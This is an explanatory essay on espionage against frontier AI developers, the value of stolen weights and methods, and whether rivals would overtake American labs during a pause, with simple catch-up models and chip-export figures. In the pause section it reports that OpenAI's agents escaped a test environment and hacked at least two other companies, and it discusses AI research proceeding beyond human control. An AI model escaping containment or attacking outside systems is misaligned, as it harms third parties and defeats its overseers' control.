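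Alfozan is charged with intercepting conversations. The original complaint gave no purpose, but prosecutors later alleged that he had Saudi backing (Reuters, *Ex-OpenAI Employee Accused of Planting Device Had Saudi Backing*, 2026) and that a Saudi military official had bought his family's plane tickets home (CBS News, *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office*, 2026). He is contesting the case, and a court released him on bond in November (Combs, *Saudi man suspected of spying on OpenAI released on bond*, 2026).

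OpenAI said in October that it had no sign that the arrested employee had taken weights, source code or customer data (ABC News, *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room*, 2026). Prosecutors have since alleged that he uploaded files to Dropbox and photographed confidential ones (Moon, *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government*, 2026). If the allegations are true, this case is closer to atomic espionage than Ding's, because a microphone in the conference room could pick up which approaches had worked and what the company planned to try next.

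As of early December 2026, no confirmed theft of a frontier model's weights seems to have become public, and no public case shows that a rival trained a model with a stolen method. This is only weak evidence that neither has happened. Hall was publicly named about 50 years after he began spying, and Seborer after more than 70. A company that discovers a theft has commercial reasons to keep quiet, and a government with stolen weights could use them secretly.

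### Aschenbrenner's argument

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that American companies were about to lose their lead through poor security. He thought that weights would matter enormously in a few years but that methods already did. His argument about methods has four main premises:

1. Better methods contribute about as much to progress as more compute does. They reduce the compute needed for a given result about threefold each year.
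2. The leading companies have stopped publishing their methods, so their advantage will build up.
3. Developers are running out of text to train on. Further progress therefore depends on new methods, such as reinforcement learning, which the companies are inventing now.
4. These methods are easy to steal. Thousands of employees have access to them, with almost no background checks, and a rival could learn many of them in a short conversation.

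He concluded that stolen methods could be worth more to China than a tenfold increase in chips. He also concluded that within 12 to 24 months the companies would leak key breakthroughs that would lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do nearly any intellectual work a person can.

The first premise implies how far ahead the leaders would have to be for this to be true. Aschenbrenner put the gain at half a power of ten a year:

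value of a lead in methods = 10^(0.5 × years ahead)

A lead of two years is worth ten times the compute, and four years a hundred times. He expected American companies to be years ahead if they kept their secrets, but a lead of five months, about how far behind Kimi K3 was when it was released, is worth only 1.6 times the compute.

That figure may still overstate the leaders' advantage, because Chinese companies keep up with less compute. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, for example, nearly matched GPT-5 about half a year later with perhaps an eleventh of the training compute. Half a year of progress at Aschenbrenner's rate would explain a factor of 1.8, which leaves a factor of about six. Distillation may account for much of that, along with Moonshot's own methods. Either way, Moonshot doesn't seem to have lacked secrets worth a factor of ten in compute.

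His third premise has held up well. Reinforcement learning became the next large source of progress, and OpenAI announced o1 about three months after the essay appeared. But DeepSeek followed within four months, so the details OpenAI kept secret seem to have given it a lead of months rather than years.

Aschenbrenner could reply that Chinese companies kept up because the secrets leaked, as he predicted. His forecast is hard to test because nobody outside the companies and the intelligence services can rule that out. But the published record contains enough other explanations for their progress, including DeepSeek's earlier work and Moonshot's original research.

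The fourth premise looks sound, since Ding copied files for a year at a company whose infrastructure Aschenbrenner considered perhaps the most secure in the industry. But theft alone doesn't give a rival the lead. A rival with all the leader's knowledge but a tenth of its chips will still be slower. To get ahead, it would also need more compute or better ideas of its own. Aschenbrenner thought China might eventually build larger data centres than the United States, which would make his argument much stronger.

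His worst case combines the two kinds of theft. If a model can do AI research, a thief who stole its weights could run thousands of copies to find new methods. He feared that China might steal such a model just as AI research was speeding up and wipe out the American lead. The number of chips matters here too, because the copies need computers to run on and more for their experiments. A thief with a tenth of the leader's chips would have fewer copies and slower experiments, but would still advance much faster than before the theft.

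### Scale or compact ideas

A 2021 argument based on the atomic spies is that the importance of theft depends on what drives AI progress. Spies are best at passing on compact ideas, such as the layout of an implosion bomb. If existing AI techniques are good enough and progress comes mainly from making models larger, theft matters little, because a spy can't supply the chips that followers lack or the will to pay for them. If progress instead depends on a few new ideas, one good spy could save a rival years.

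The argument allows for cases in between. Even a company that only scales up known techniques has to solve many engineering problems, and atomic spies sent thousands of pages on engineering. They had more trouble sending tacit knowledge. In AI, this includes a researcher's sense of which experiments are worth trying, and to get that, a rival might do better to hire the researcher than to spy.

Since 2021 both scale and ideas have turned out to matter. Most of R1's training compute went into its base model, as one would expect if scale were decisive. But scale can't explain how K2.5 came so close to GPT-5, and the reasoning models depended on an idea simple enough to state in a sentence. According to the 2021 argument, that idea should have been valuable to steal, but DeepSeek apparently didn't need to steal it.

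A short idea is worth stealing only if rivals would take a long time to find it themselves. The idea of a two-stage hydrogen bomb was short, but a spy who delivered it early could have saved the Soviet Union years. The American tests didn't reveal the method, only a few people in each country could work on the problem, and each full test took years to prepare. By contrast, OpenAI named its method when it announced o1, and many groups could try versions of it within weeks. Theft could become more valuable if leading AI developers kept their best models for internal use and said nothing about how they worked.

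Stolen information can also weaken controls on materials. Western control of the best uranium ore made a uranium-235 bomb harder for the Soviets to produce, but intelligence on plutonium helped them build a plutonium bomb instead. Aschenbrenner makes a similar point about American limits on chip sales. He guesses that the limits make computing about three times as expensive for Chinese companies, so a stolen method that cuts the compute needed to a third would cancel their effect.

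### The costs of secrecy

Wellerstein, who published a history of American nuclear secrecy in 2021, warns that secrecy rules are hard to remove and may not stop a technology from spreading. He thinks secrecy might suit information that others are unlikely to discover, that could do much more harm than good, and that its holders can actually control. The first condition makes secrecy easier to justify for model weights than for training methods. Others can often discover training methods themselves, as DeepSeek showed. Nobody will arrive at the same trillions of numbers by accident, though a rival may train an equally good model.

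Officials can also use secrecy to hide information from people at home. Groves feared that Congress would discover the Manhattan Project's budget and cut off its funding, so he put much of his security effort into preventing leaks that would reveal it. He admitted after the war that this effort had not concentrated on finding disloyal staff. The FBI and army intelligence, which were hostile to each other, shared the job of catching spies. Fuchs and Hall reported to Moscow on the project while it stayed hidden from Germany and most American politicians.

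Secrecy could make an AI model's faults harder to find. Outside researchers can't examine a secret model, and a company that discovers how to detect a dangerous flaw may not tell its rivals, who need to know it just as much. Secrecy may have been one reason the United States built a large stock of hydrogen bombs during the early Cold War without seriously studying what a war fought with them would do.

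Background checks also have drawbacks. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* cites an estimate that nearly half of top AI researchers come from China, and notes that standard government checks can take years. Suspicion of foreign researchers has hurt the United States before. In the 1950s it deported the rocket engineer Qian Xuesen on unproven suspicion of spying, and he went on to build China's missiles.

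These harms have to be weighed against those of espionage, which also damages trust between countries. The exposure of Nunn May in 1946 may have made governments less likely to agree to international control of atomic energy. People who want countries to cooperate on AI therefore have some reason to oppose spying, whichever side benefits.

### Whether a company can keep out a state

In 2024 RAND, an American research institute, published a report that set out five levels of security for model weights. The first keeps out amateur hackers, and the fifth is meant to withstand the most capable states, whose operations may involve more than a thousand people and last for years. These states might recruit employees, tamper with hardware before delivery, or measure a data centre's electricity use to learn what its computers are doing.

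Sella Nevo, the report's lead author, told AI Frontiers that there is no reliable way to be sure nobody can extract an AI system's weights once it is connected to the internet. Researchers have already recovered parts of an OpenAI model by sending it queries. Engineers know from decades of experience that an encryption key can stay secret through 100 million uses, but they have no comparable experience with AI models. A company could keep its best model on isolated computers, but then couldn't sell access to it.

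Aschenbrenner believes only a government project could provide enough protection. He cites a security expert who thought China could probably still steal the weights after a private crash programme to improve security, if it made the theft its first priority. Companies also have little incentive to tighten security. If strict security slows one company by 10%, its competitors gain, even though the country would be better off if all of them accepted the delay.

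Protecting model weights and secrets may be a smaller task than it sounds. Nevo says that most employees don't need to read the full weights, so the strictest rules would apply only to small groups. Aschenbrenner thinks that only dozens of people need the key details of any given breakthrough. He also points to trading firms, which keep methods secret that an employee could explain to a competitor in an hour. But those firms are mostly guarding against competitors, which have far fewer means of stealing secrets than an intelligence service does.

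Some people who want stronger protection have proposed a target: a top-priority Chinese operation lasting two years should fail 80 to 90% of the time. Critics doubt that anyone could protect a file in constant use that well. Even if every company did, a thief would need only one success. With three leading companies, each with an independent 85% chance of holding out:

chance that all three hold out = 0.85³ ≈ 61%

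The thief would then have a 39% chance of getting at least one frontier model.

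## What rivals would do if the leading AI developers paused

Many Americans who worry about Chinese AI believe both that Chinese developers keep up by copying American models and that China would take the lead if American developers paused. These beliefs are in tension, because developers who could only copy would run out of things to copy soon after the Americans stopped. In the summer of 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for "a crack down on industrial-scale distillation operations" (Willison, 2026). That July he also signed a letter warning that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone.

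Both beliefs can be true if Chinese developers get part of their progress by copying and the rest from their own work. A pause would then slow them without stopping them, and they would eventually pass a leader that stayed paused.

### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

Amodei signed "Pacing the Frontier", a letter that employees of the leading AI companies published on 28 July 2026. By the next day it had 1,224 signatures, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, and about a tenth of Anthropic's staff had signed. The signatories feared that AI systems would soon automate AI research and that progress would outrun human control. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet, as Nolan (2026) also pointed out in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI,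 and Meta*. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter.

A week earlier OpenAI had revealed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and hacked at least two other companies. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident had forced OpenAI to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Axios compared the AI companies' position to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would do better if both cooperated than if both defected.

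Dean Ball, who signed as OpenAI's head of strategic futures, thought an agreement between the United States and China would be enough to begin with. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, welcomed the letter but thought it understated the danger and should have used the word "stop". Tim Fist pointed out that the signatories hadn't said what form a slowdown would take. He suggested starting with better government monitoring and stricter enforcement of chip export limits. The letter reminded one of Mowshowitz's readers of the physicists who built nuclear weapons but had little influence when they petitioned against them.

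In September the state legislators behind three AI safety laws went further and urged the companies to agree immediately on a pacing framework among themselves, in a statement on the New York State Assembly website (2026).

Arguments about a pause often go wrong because the two sides have different pauses in mind. Astral Codex Ten's *Every Debate On Pausing AI* satirises this in a dialogue where the supporter keeps proposing a joint pause with China and the opponent keeps attacking a unilateral one. Anthropic says it would expect to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. In *When AI builds itself*, published in June, the company admits that verifying a pause would be hard because training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos. Trust is also scarce. A commentary from Fudan University, *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model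 R&D?* (2026), noted that Anthropic had reportedly filed to sell shares to the public only days before proposing a pause.

The effect of a unilateral pause matters even to people who want a joint one, because it shows what a country would lose if the other side cheated. That effect also depends on who pauses. If one American company stopped alone, another American company would take the lead within weeks, and China would be largely irrelevant. Anthropic likewise writes that a pause by one laboratory would merely change the front-runner.

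### Whether American restraint would be enough

mtslive's *America First*, an essay written just after the letter, makes the case that a pause would not need China's agreement. If Chinese companies progress mainly by learning from public American models, then American companies could slow everyone down by slowing themselves. A treaty might take years, while a few companies in one country could act quickly. The author calls this speculation and proposes measuring how much of each foreign model derives from the public capabilities of American ones. Nobody seems to have published a reliable measurement of this kind.

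Fedasiuk thinks that ending distillation would only slow Chinese progress, and doubts that anyone could enforce a ban on it, because any customer who can read a model's answers can turn them into training data. If the leading developers paused but kept selling their existing models, followers could therefore keep learning from those models until they caught up.

Rivals might also replace what they could no longer copy. In *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be*, Beren (2026) draws on experience at Zyphra, an AI company that distils other models. Like Lambert, Beren thinks the larger gains come from reinforcement learning. Beren also argues that Chinese companies could pay Chinese experts to write training data, but prefer distillation because managing people is slow, expensive and annoying. If that is right, Chinese companies copy more today than they need to.

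Anthropic's *2028* (2026) describes two scenarios. In the first, the United States tightens chip controls and curbs distillation, and American models are 12 to 24 months ahead by 2028. In the second, it does neither, and Chinese companies are close behind or even overtake. Anthropic attributes their present closeness to talent, evasion of the chip controls and distillation. Its fear that they could overtake is consistent with this, because in the second scenario they gain computing power as well as answers to copy. Neither scenario includes an American pause, so *2028* is evidence of what Anthropic thinks would happen if rivals had more chips, but only indirect evidence of what they would do if the leading developers paused.

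### A fixed target and an open one

The atomic bomb was a fixed goal that the United States had already reached. If American scientists had closed Los Alamos in the autumn of 1945, the Nagasaki design would still have worked. Kurchatov would have needed the same uranium, reactor and explosives, and he would probably have tested his bomb at about the same time.

A paused AI frontier would be a similar target, but only up to the level of the last model the leaders had shown. Followers would know they could reach that level, and they could keep querying the model if it stayed on sale. Nobody would have shown them what worked beyond it. Arbel and Tokson argue in *The AI Race Isn't Real* (2026) that OpenAI's o1 gave competitors a "confirmed target" because it settled whether long reasoning would pay off at scale. If the leaders paused, they would confirm no more targets, and a company that wanted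 to put thousands of chips into a new method would again be taking the risk that OpenAI took before o1.

Khariton's group went past its fixed target in 1951 by improving a known design, but the hydrogen bomb needed a new principle. Without the Bravo test, the Soviets might have kept enlarging the Layer Cake for some time.

Companies trailing in AI have one advantage that weapon designers lacked. Developers have found that models improve fairly predictably as they add compute and data, so a company with enough chips can expect to build a better model without a new idea or an example to follow. A company that is short of chips has to rely more on new ideas, which are riskier when no one has shown that they work.

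Epoch AI thinks a follower short of compute can keep up with the leader by inventing its own methods, reproducing the leader's or training on the leader's outputs, but can overtake it only with its own inventions. It doubts that such followers invent faster. Most major advances, including reasoning models, came from companies with plenty of compute, which can run more experiments and pay more for talent. Gordon quotes a more hopeful view from Moonshot's president, Yutong Zhang, who said a lack of compute "forced us to focus on fundamental research and efficiency". A shortage may well make researchers look harder for ways to save compute, but they still need chips to test whether an idea works in a large model.

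### How soon a follower would pass

A simple model shows how the two beliefs fit together. Suppose the leader gains 12 units of capability a year and the follower trails by 6 units, a lag of six months, roughly what most estimates gave for Kimi K3. The follower advances partly through its own work and partly through spillovers, meaning anything it learns from the leader through copying, publications or talk. Spillovers grow with the gap, because a follower that is further behind has more left to learn:

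follower's speed = own work + spillover rate × gap

If the follower's own work yields 6 units a year, the spillover rate is 1 a year and the gap is 6 units, the follower's speed is 6 + 1 × 6 = 12 units a year. It therefore keeps pace with the leader and stays six months behind.

Now the leader halts. The follower keeps working, but as the gap closes it has less to learn from the leader:

gap after t years = 12 × e^(−t) − 6

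The follower catches up when e^(−t) is one half, after about 0.69 years (just over eight months). From then on it relies only on its own work and advances at 6 units a year, half its old speed.

The table varies the share of progress that the follower makes on its own. Each row uses a spillover rate at which the follower was keeping pace before the halt.

| Follower's own share | Reaches the halted leader | Speed after that | One year after the halt | Two years after the halt |
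|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Never | Close to zero | 0.8 units behind | 0.1 units behind |
| A quarter | After 11 months | 3 a year | 0.2 ahead | 3.2 ahead |
| Half | After 8 months | 6 a year | 1.8 ahead | 7.8 ahead |
| Three quarters | After 7 months | 9 a year | 3.8 ahead | 12.8 ahead |
| All | After 6 months | 12 a year | 6 ahead | 18 ahead |

Without the pause, the leader would have gained 12 units in the first year and 24 over two years. In the middle row, the leader is overtaken, but the best model in the world improves by less than 2 units in the first year instead of 12. So those who say a pause would hand China the lead and those who say it would slow everyone down could both be right.

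How much the follower copies barely affects when it overtakes the leader, provided it does at least a quarter of the work itself. Copying does strongly affect how fast the follower advances afterwards. The dispute about distillation therefore matters less for whether a pausing leader would lose its place than for how fast the frontier would move after that.

Withdrawing the leader's models from sale would help only a little. If all spillovers stopped on the day of the halt, a follower whose own work yields 6 units a year would need a year to close the gap instead of eight months. Cutting off copying does much more when the leader keeps developing its models. The follower would then fall another 6 units behind each year, and its lag would grow from 6 months to 12 after one year and 18 after two. That is within the range Anthropic hopes for by 2028.

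The leader need not lose its lead permanently. If it resumed at full speed when the follower caught up, and nothing else had changed, it would regain half of its old lead in about eight months. This assumes that its researchers had stayed and kept their skills. Not all American weapon designers did so when nuclear testing stopped in 1958.

The numbers are only illustrative, since capability doesn't lie on a single scale and nobody knows the follower's true share. The model also holds the follower's own work constant. A pause could reduce that work by leaving Chinese researchers with fewer American papers to read. It could also lead the follower to do more, if companies moved staff from copying to research or a government saw a chance to take the lead.

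If the leading AI developers paused, a rival government might not want to gamble on an expensive search beyond the frontier. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* describes China's strategy as "fast follow", which means staying a year or two behind in models and concentrating on using AI in factories, robots and weapons. A country with that strategy has less reason to pay for such a search. However, the Soviet Union expanded its bomb programme enormously once Stalin saw the weapon's value, so China's present strategy is weak evidence of what it would do if the lead were within reach.

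### Chips as the new uranium

Chips now hold back Chinese developers much as uranium held back Kurchatov. Chinese companies have far fewer of them than American ones, though the estimates differ with what they count:

- Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the computing power of the leading AI chips sold in recent years, as of the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. This leaves out smuggled chips.
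- About 10% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in China, including chips made there, and 72% in the United States, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*.
- China has access to about an eighth of the world's AI compute if one also counts foreign chips that its companies rent over the internet, according to ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*.

Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's compute. The true number could be less than half that or more than twice as large.

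China can't soon make up the difference itself. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's main designer of AI chips, will produce about 880,000 H100-equivalents in 2026, while Nvidia will produce 23 million. The main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that feeds data to the processor. If Huawei used only Chinese-made memory, its output could stay at about 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Even if it smuggled in ten times as much memory as China could make that year, its output would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's.

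American policy could ease China's shortage of AI chips faster than Chinese factories can. Washington approved sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China in late 2025, although Beijing reportedly urged some companies to hold off buying. Three million H200s would give China computing power that it could not produce itself until 2028 or 2029, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*.

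Suppose the follower's own work is proportional to its supply of chips. This probably exaggerates the importance of chips, since researchers can make do with fewer, but it shows the direction of each policy's effect. In every row, the leader halts when it is 6 units ahead.

| Change on the day of the halt | Follower's own work | Reaches the halted leader |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 a year | After 8 months |
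| Smuggled third of its chips lost | 4 a year | After 11 months |
| Leader's models withdrawn, all other spillovers stopped | 6 a year | After 12 months |
| Chips lost and spillovers stopped | 4 a year | After 18 months |
| Chips doubled through legal sales | 12 a year | After 5 months |

A leader that wanted to pause without losing its place would therefore care a great deal about chip exports. Astral Codex Ten criticises some officials who attack safety rules for helping China but favour selling it chips, which would erode the American lead far more. It estimates that safety rules like those then under discussion would add 1 or 2% to training costs, while selling China advanced chips freely could cut the American compute advantage from at least tenfold to about twofold. It adds that tags reporting a chip's location would make smuggling harder and a joint pause easier to verify.

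The comparison with uranium has limits. A first bomb needs a fixed amount of fissile material, so once the Soviets had enough uranium to run their reactor, a shortage of ore could no longer delay the test. Rivals trying to match paused AI developers would also have a fixed target, and the compute needed to reach it would fall as methods improved. If that compute falls threefold a year, as Aschenbrenner estimated, a tenfold shortage would disappear in about two years without any new chips. A company trying to go beyond that target would keep running short because it would keep needing larger training runs.

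Chips are also harder to guard because rivals can rent them remotely, whereas the Soviet Union could not have rented an American reactor. Anthropic cites a report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their main models on American chips in South-East Asian data centres. Export law doesn't prevent this because it covers sales rather than remote use.

### AI systems that do AI research

So far the model assumes that the follower's own work continues at a steady rate, but AI systems increasingly do that work. At Anthropic, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company adopted in May 2026. In a March survey of 130 research staff, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with the company's best model as with no AI, though Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. Anthropic also repeatedly tests how much its models can speed up the code that trains a small model.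 The speedup rose from threefold in May 2025 to 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speedup.

While the leaders keep working, using AI to automate AI research probably widens their lead, because a company with more chips can run more AI systems as researchers. Epoch AI calls this automation a wildcard that could increase the gap between American and Chinese models even if the gap in chips stayed the same.

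During a pause, AI that can do AI research would help the follower, and how much would depend on when the leaders stopped. If they stopped before their models could do most AI research, followers would have to work out for themselves how to build models that could. If they stopped afterwards, followers would know it was possible and might have such a model within months. Suppose that reaching the halted leader's level doubled the follower's own work from 6 to 12 units a year. The follower would then pass the leader, moving as fast as the leader had before it stopped. The pause would have delayed the frontier by only a few months, which is a reason to pause early.

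Arbel and Tokson doubt that self-improving AI would keep accelerating, because most technologies show diminishing returns and hardware would soon limit it. Anthropic likewise expects that if AI systems did all the research, the pace would depend on compute or on how quickly they found ways to use it better. A Chinese company in that position would have automated researchers but perhaps a tenth of the chips to run them on.

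Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher whose post Willison (2026) quotes, suggested a rule for slowing this process down. The company with the top model would not use it for frontier research, but everyone else could. Howard argued that the frontier, by definition, could not then advance. The rule would even out the competition, but the frontier would keep advancing, because other companies could use the top model to build a better one, and the company they overtook could then use the new one.

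### Models that stay inside the company

Public models may not show where the frontier is. Tang Jie, a founder of Zhipu AI, warned that the gap with the United States might be widening because American companies had many unreleased models, according to eWeek's *China's AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US*. Chinese companies publish many of their best models, although Anthropic thinks they have begun to keep more of them private.

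mtslive points out that American companies could slow their public releases while continuing internally, which might slow everyone else and keep the American lead. In the model, suppose the leader stops releasing anything but still gains 12 units a year in private. The follower reaches the last public level after eight months as before, but the leader is by then about 8 units further on. After a year its true lead has grown from 6 units to about 10.

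This is a better way to stay ahead than pausing, but as a safety measure it does not address the danger that "Pacing the Frontier" describes, because AI systems would be automating AI research inside the companies, out of public view.

The leading companies would also have to keep the existence of their models secret. When Anthropic described the hacking abilities of its unreleased Mythos model in April 2026, it showed rivals that such a model was possible. A pause could unintentionally do the same if the companies announced that they were stopping because of something an internal model had done. Truman's 1950 announcement revealed even less, and it set off a full Soviet hydrogen bomb programme.

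### What a temporary lead is for

People who fear being overtaken assume that being ahead is worth a great deal. Gwern, in *'Winning' AI Arms Races*, asks those who want to win such a race what they would do next. Suppose the United States built artificial general intelligence a year before China. China would see that it was possible and start a crash programme. The United States would then have about a year to sabotage the Chinese effort, bomb it, offer China a share of the technology to stop, or enjoy the economic growth until China caught up. Gwern thinks that few advocates of racing have chosen one of these options or explained why a government would carry it out.

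Gwern compares this with the Manhattan Project, whose leaders should have asked the same question once it was clear that neither Germany nor Japan had a serious rival programme. The United States did not use its four-year nuclear monopoly to prevent a Soviet bomb. John von Neumann favoured attacking Moscow with nuclear weapons, but the government was never going to do that.

Anthropic argues that a lead of 12 to 24 months would give democracies time to set the rules for AI, strengthen their defences against hacking and negotiate with China from a better position. Arbel and Tokson accept that a lead has some value but think it is much like a lead in any other important industry. They note that some leads in hardware, such as in the machines that print the most advanced chips, have lasted for decades because they depend on factories and skills that are hard to copy.

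A lead also gives a developer time to pause and test its models without falling behind, and a larger lead gives it more time. In the model, if the leader were 12 months ahead and all spillovers had stopped, a follower gaining 6 units a year would need two years to draw level. Policies that Anthropic recommends for staying ahead would therefore also make a long pause less risky. Mowshowitz doubts that companies or governments would often be willing to use up their whole lead on a pause. One person he quotes, who once thought slowing down was pointless, now sees AI agents speeding up the best alignment researchers so much that six extra months might decide the outcome.
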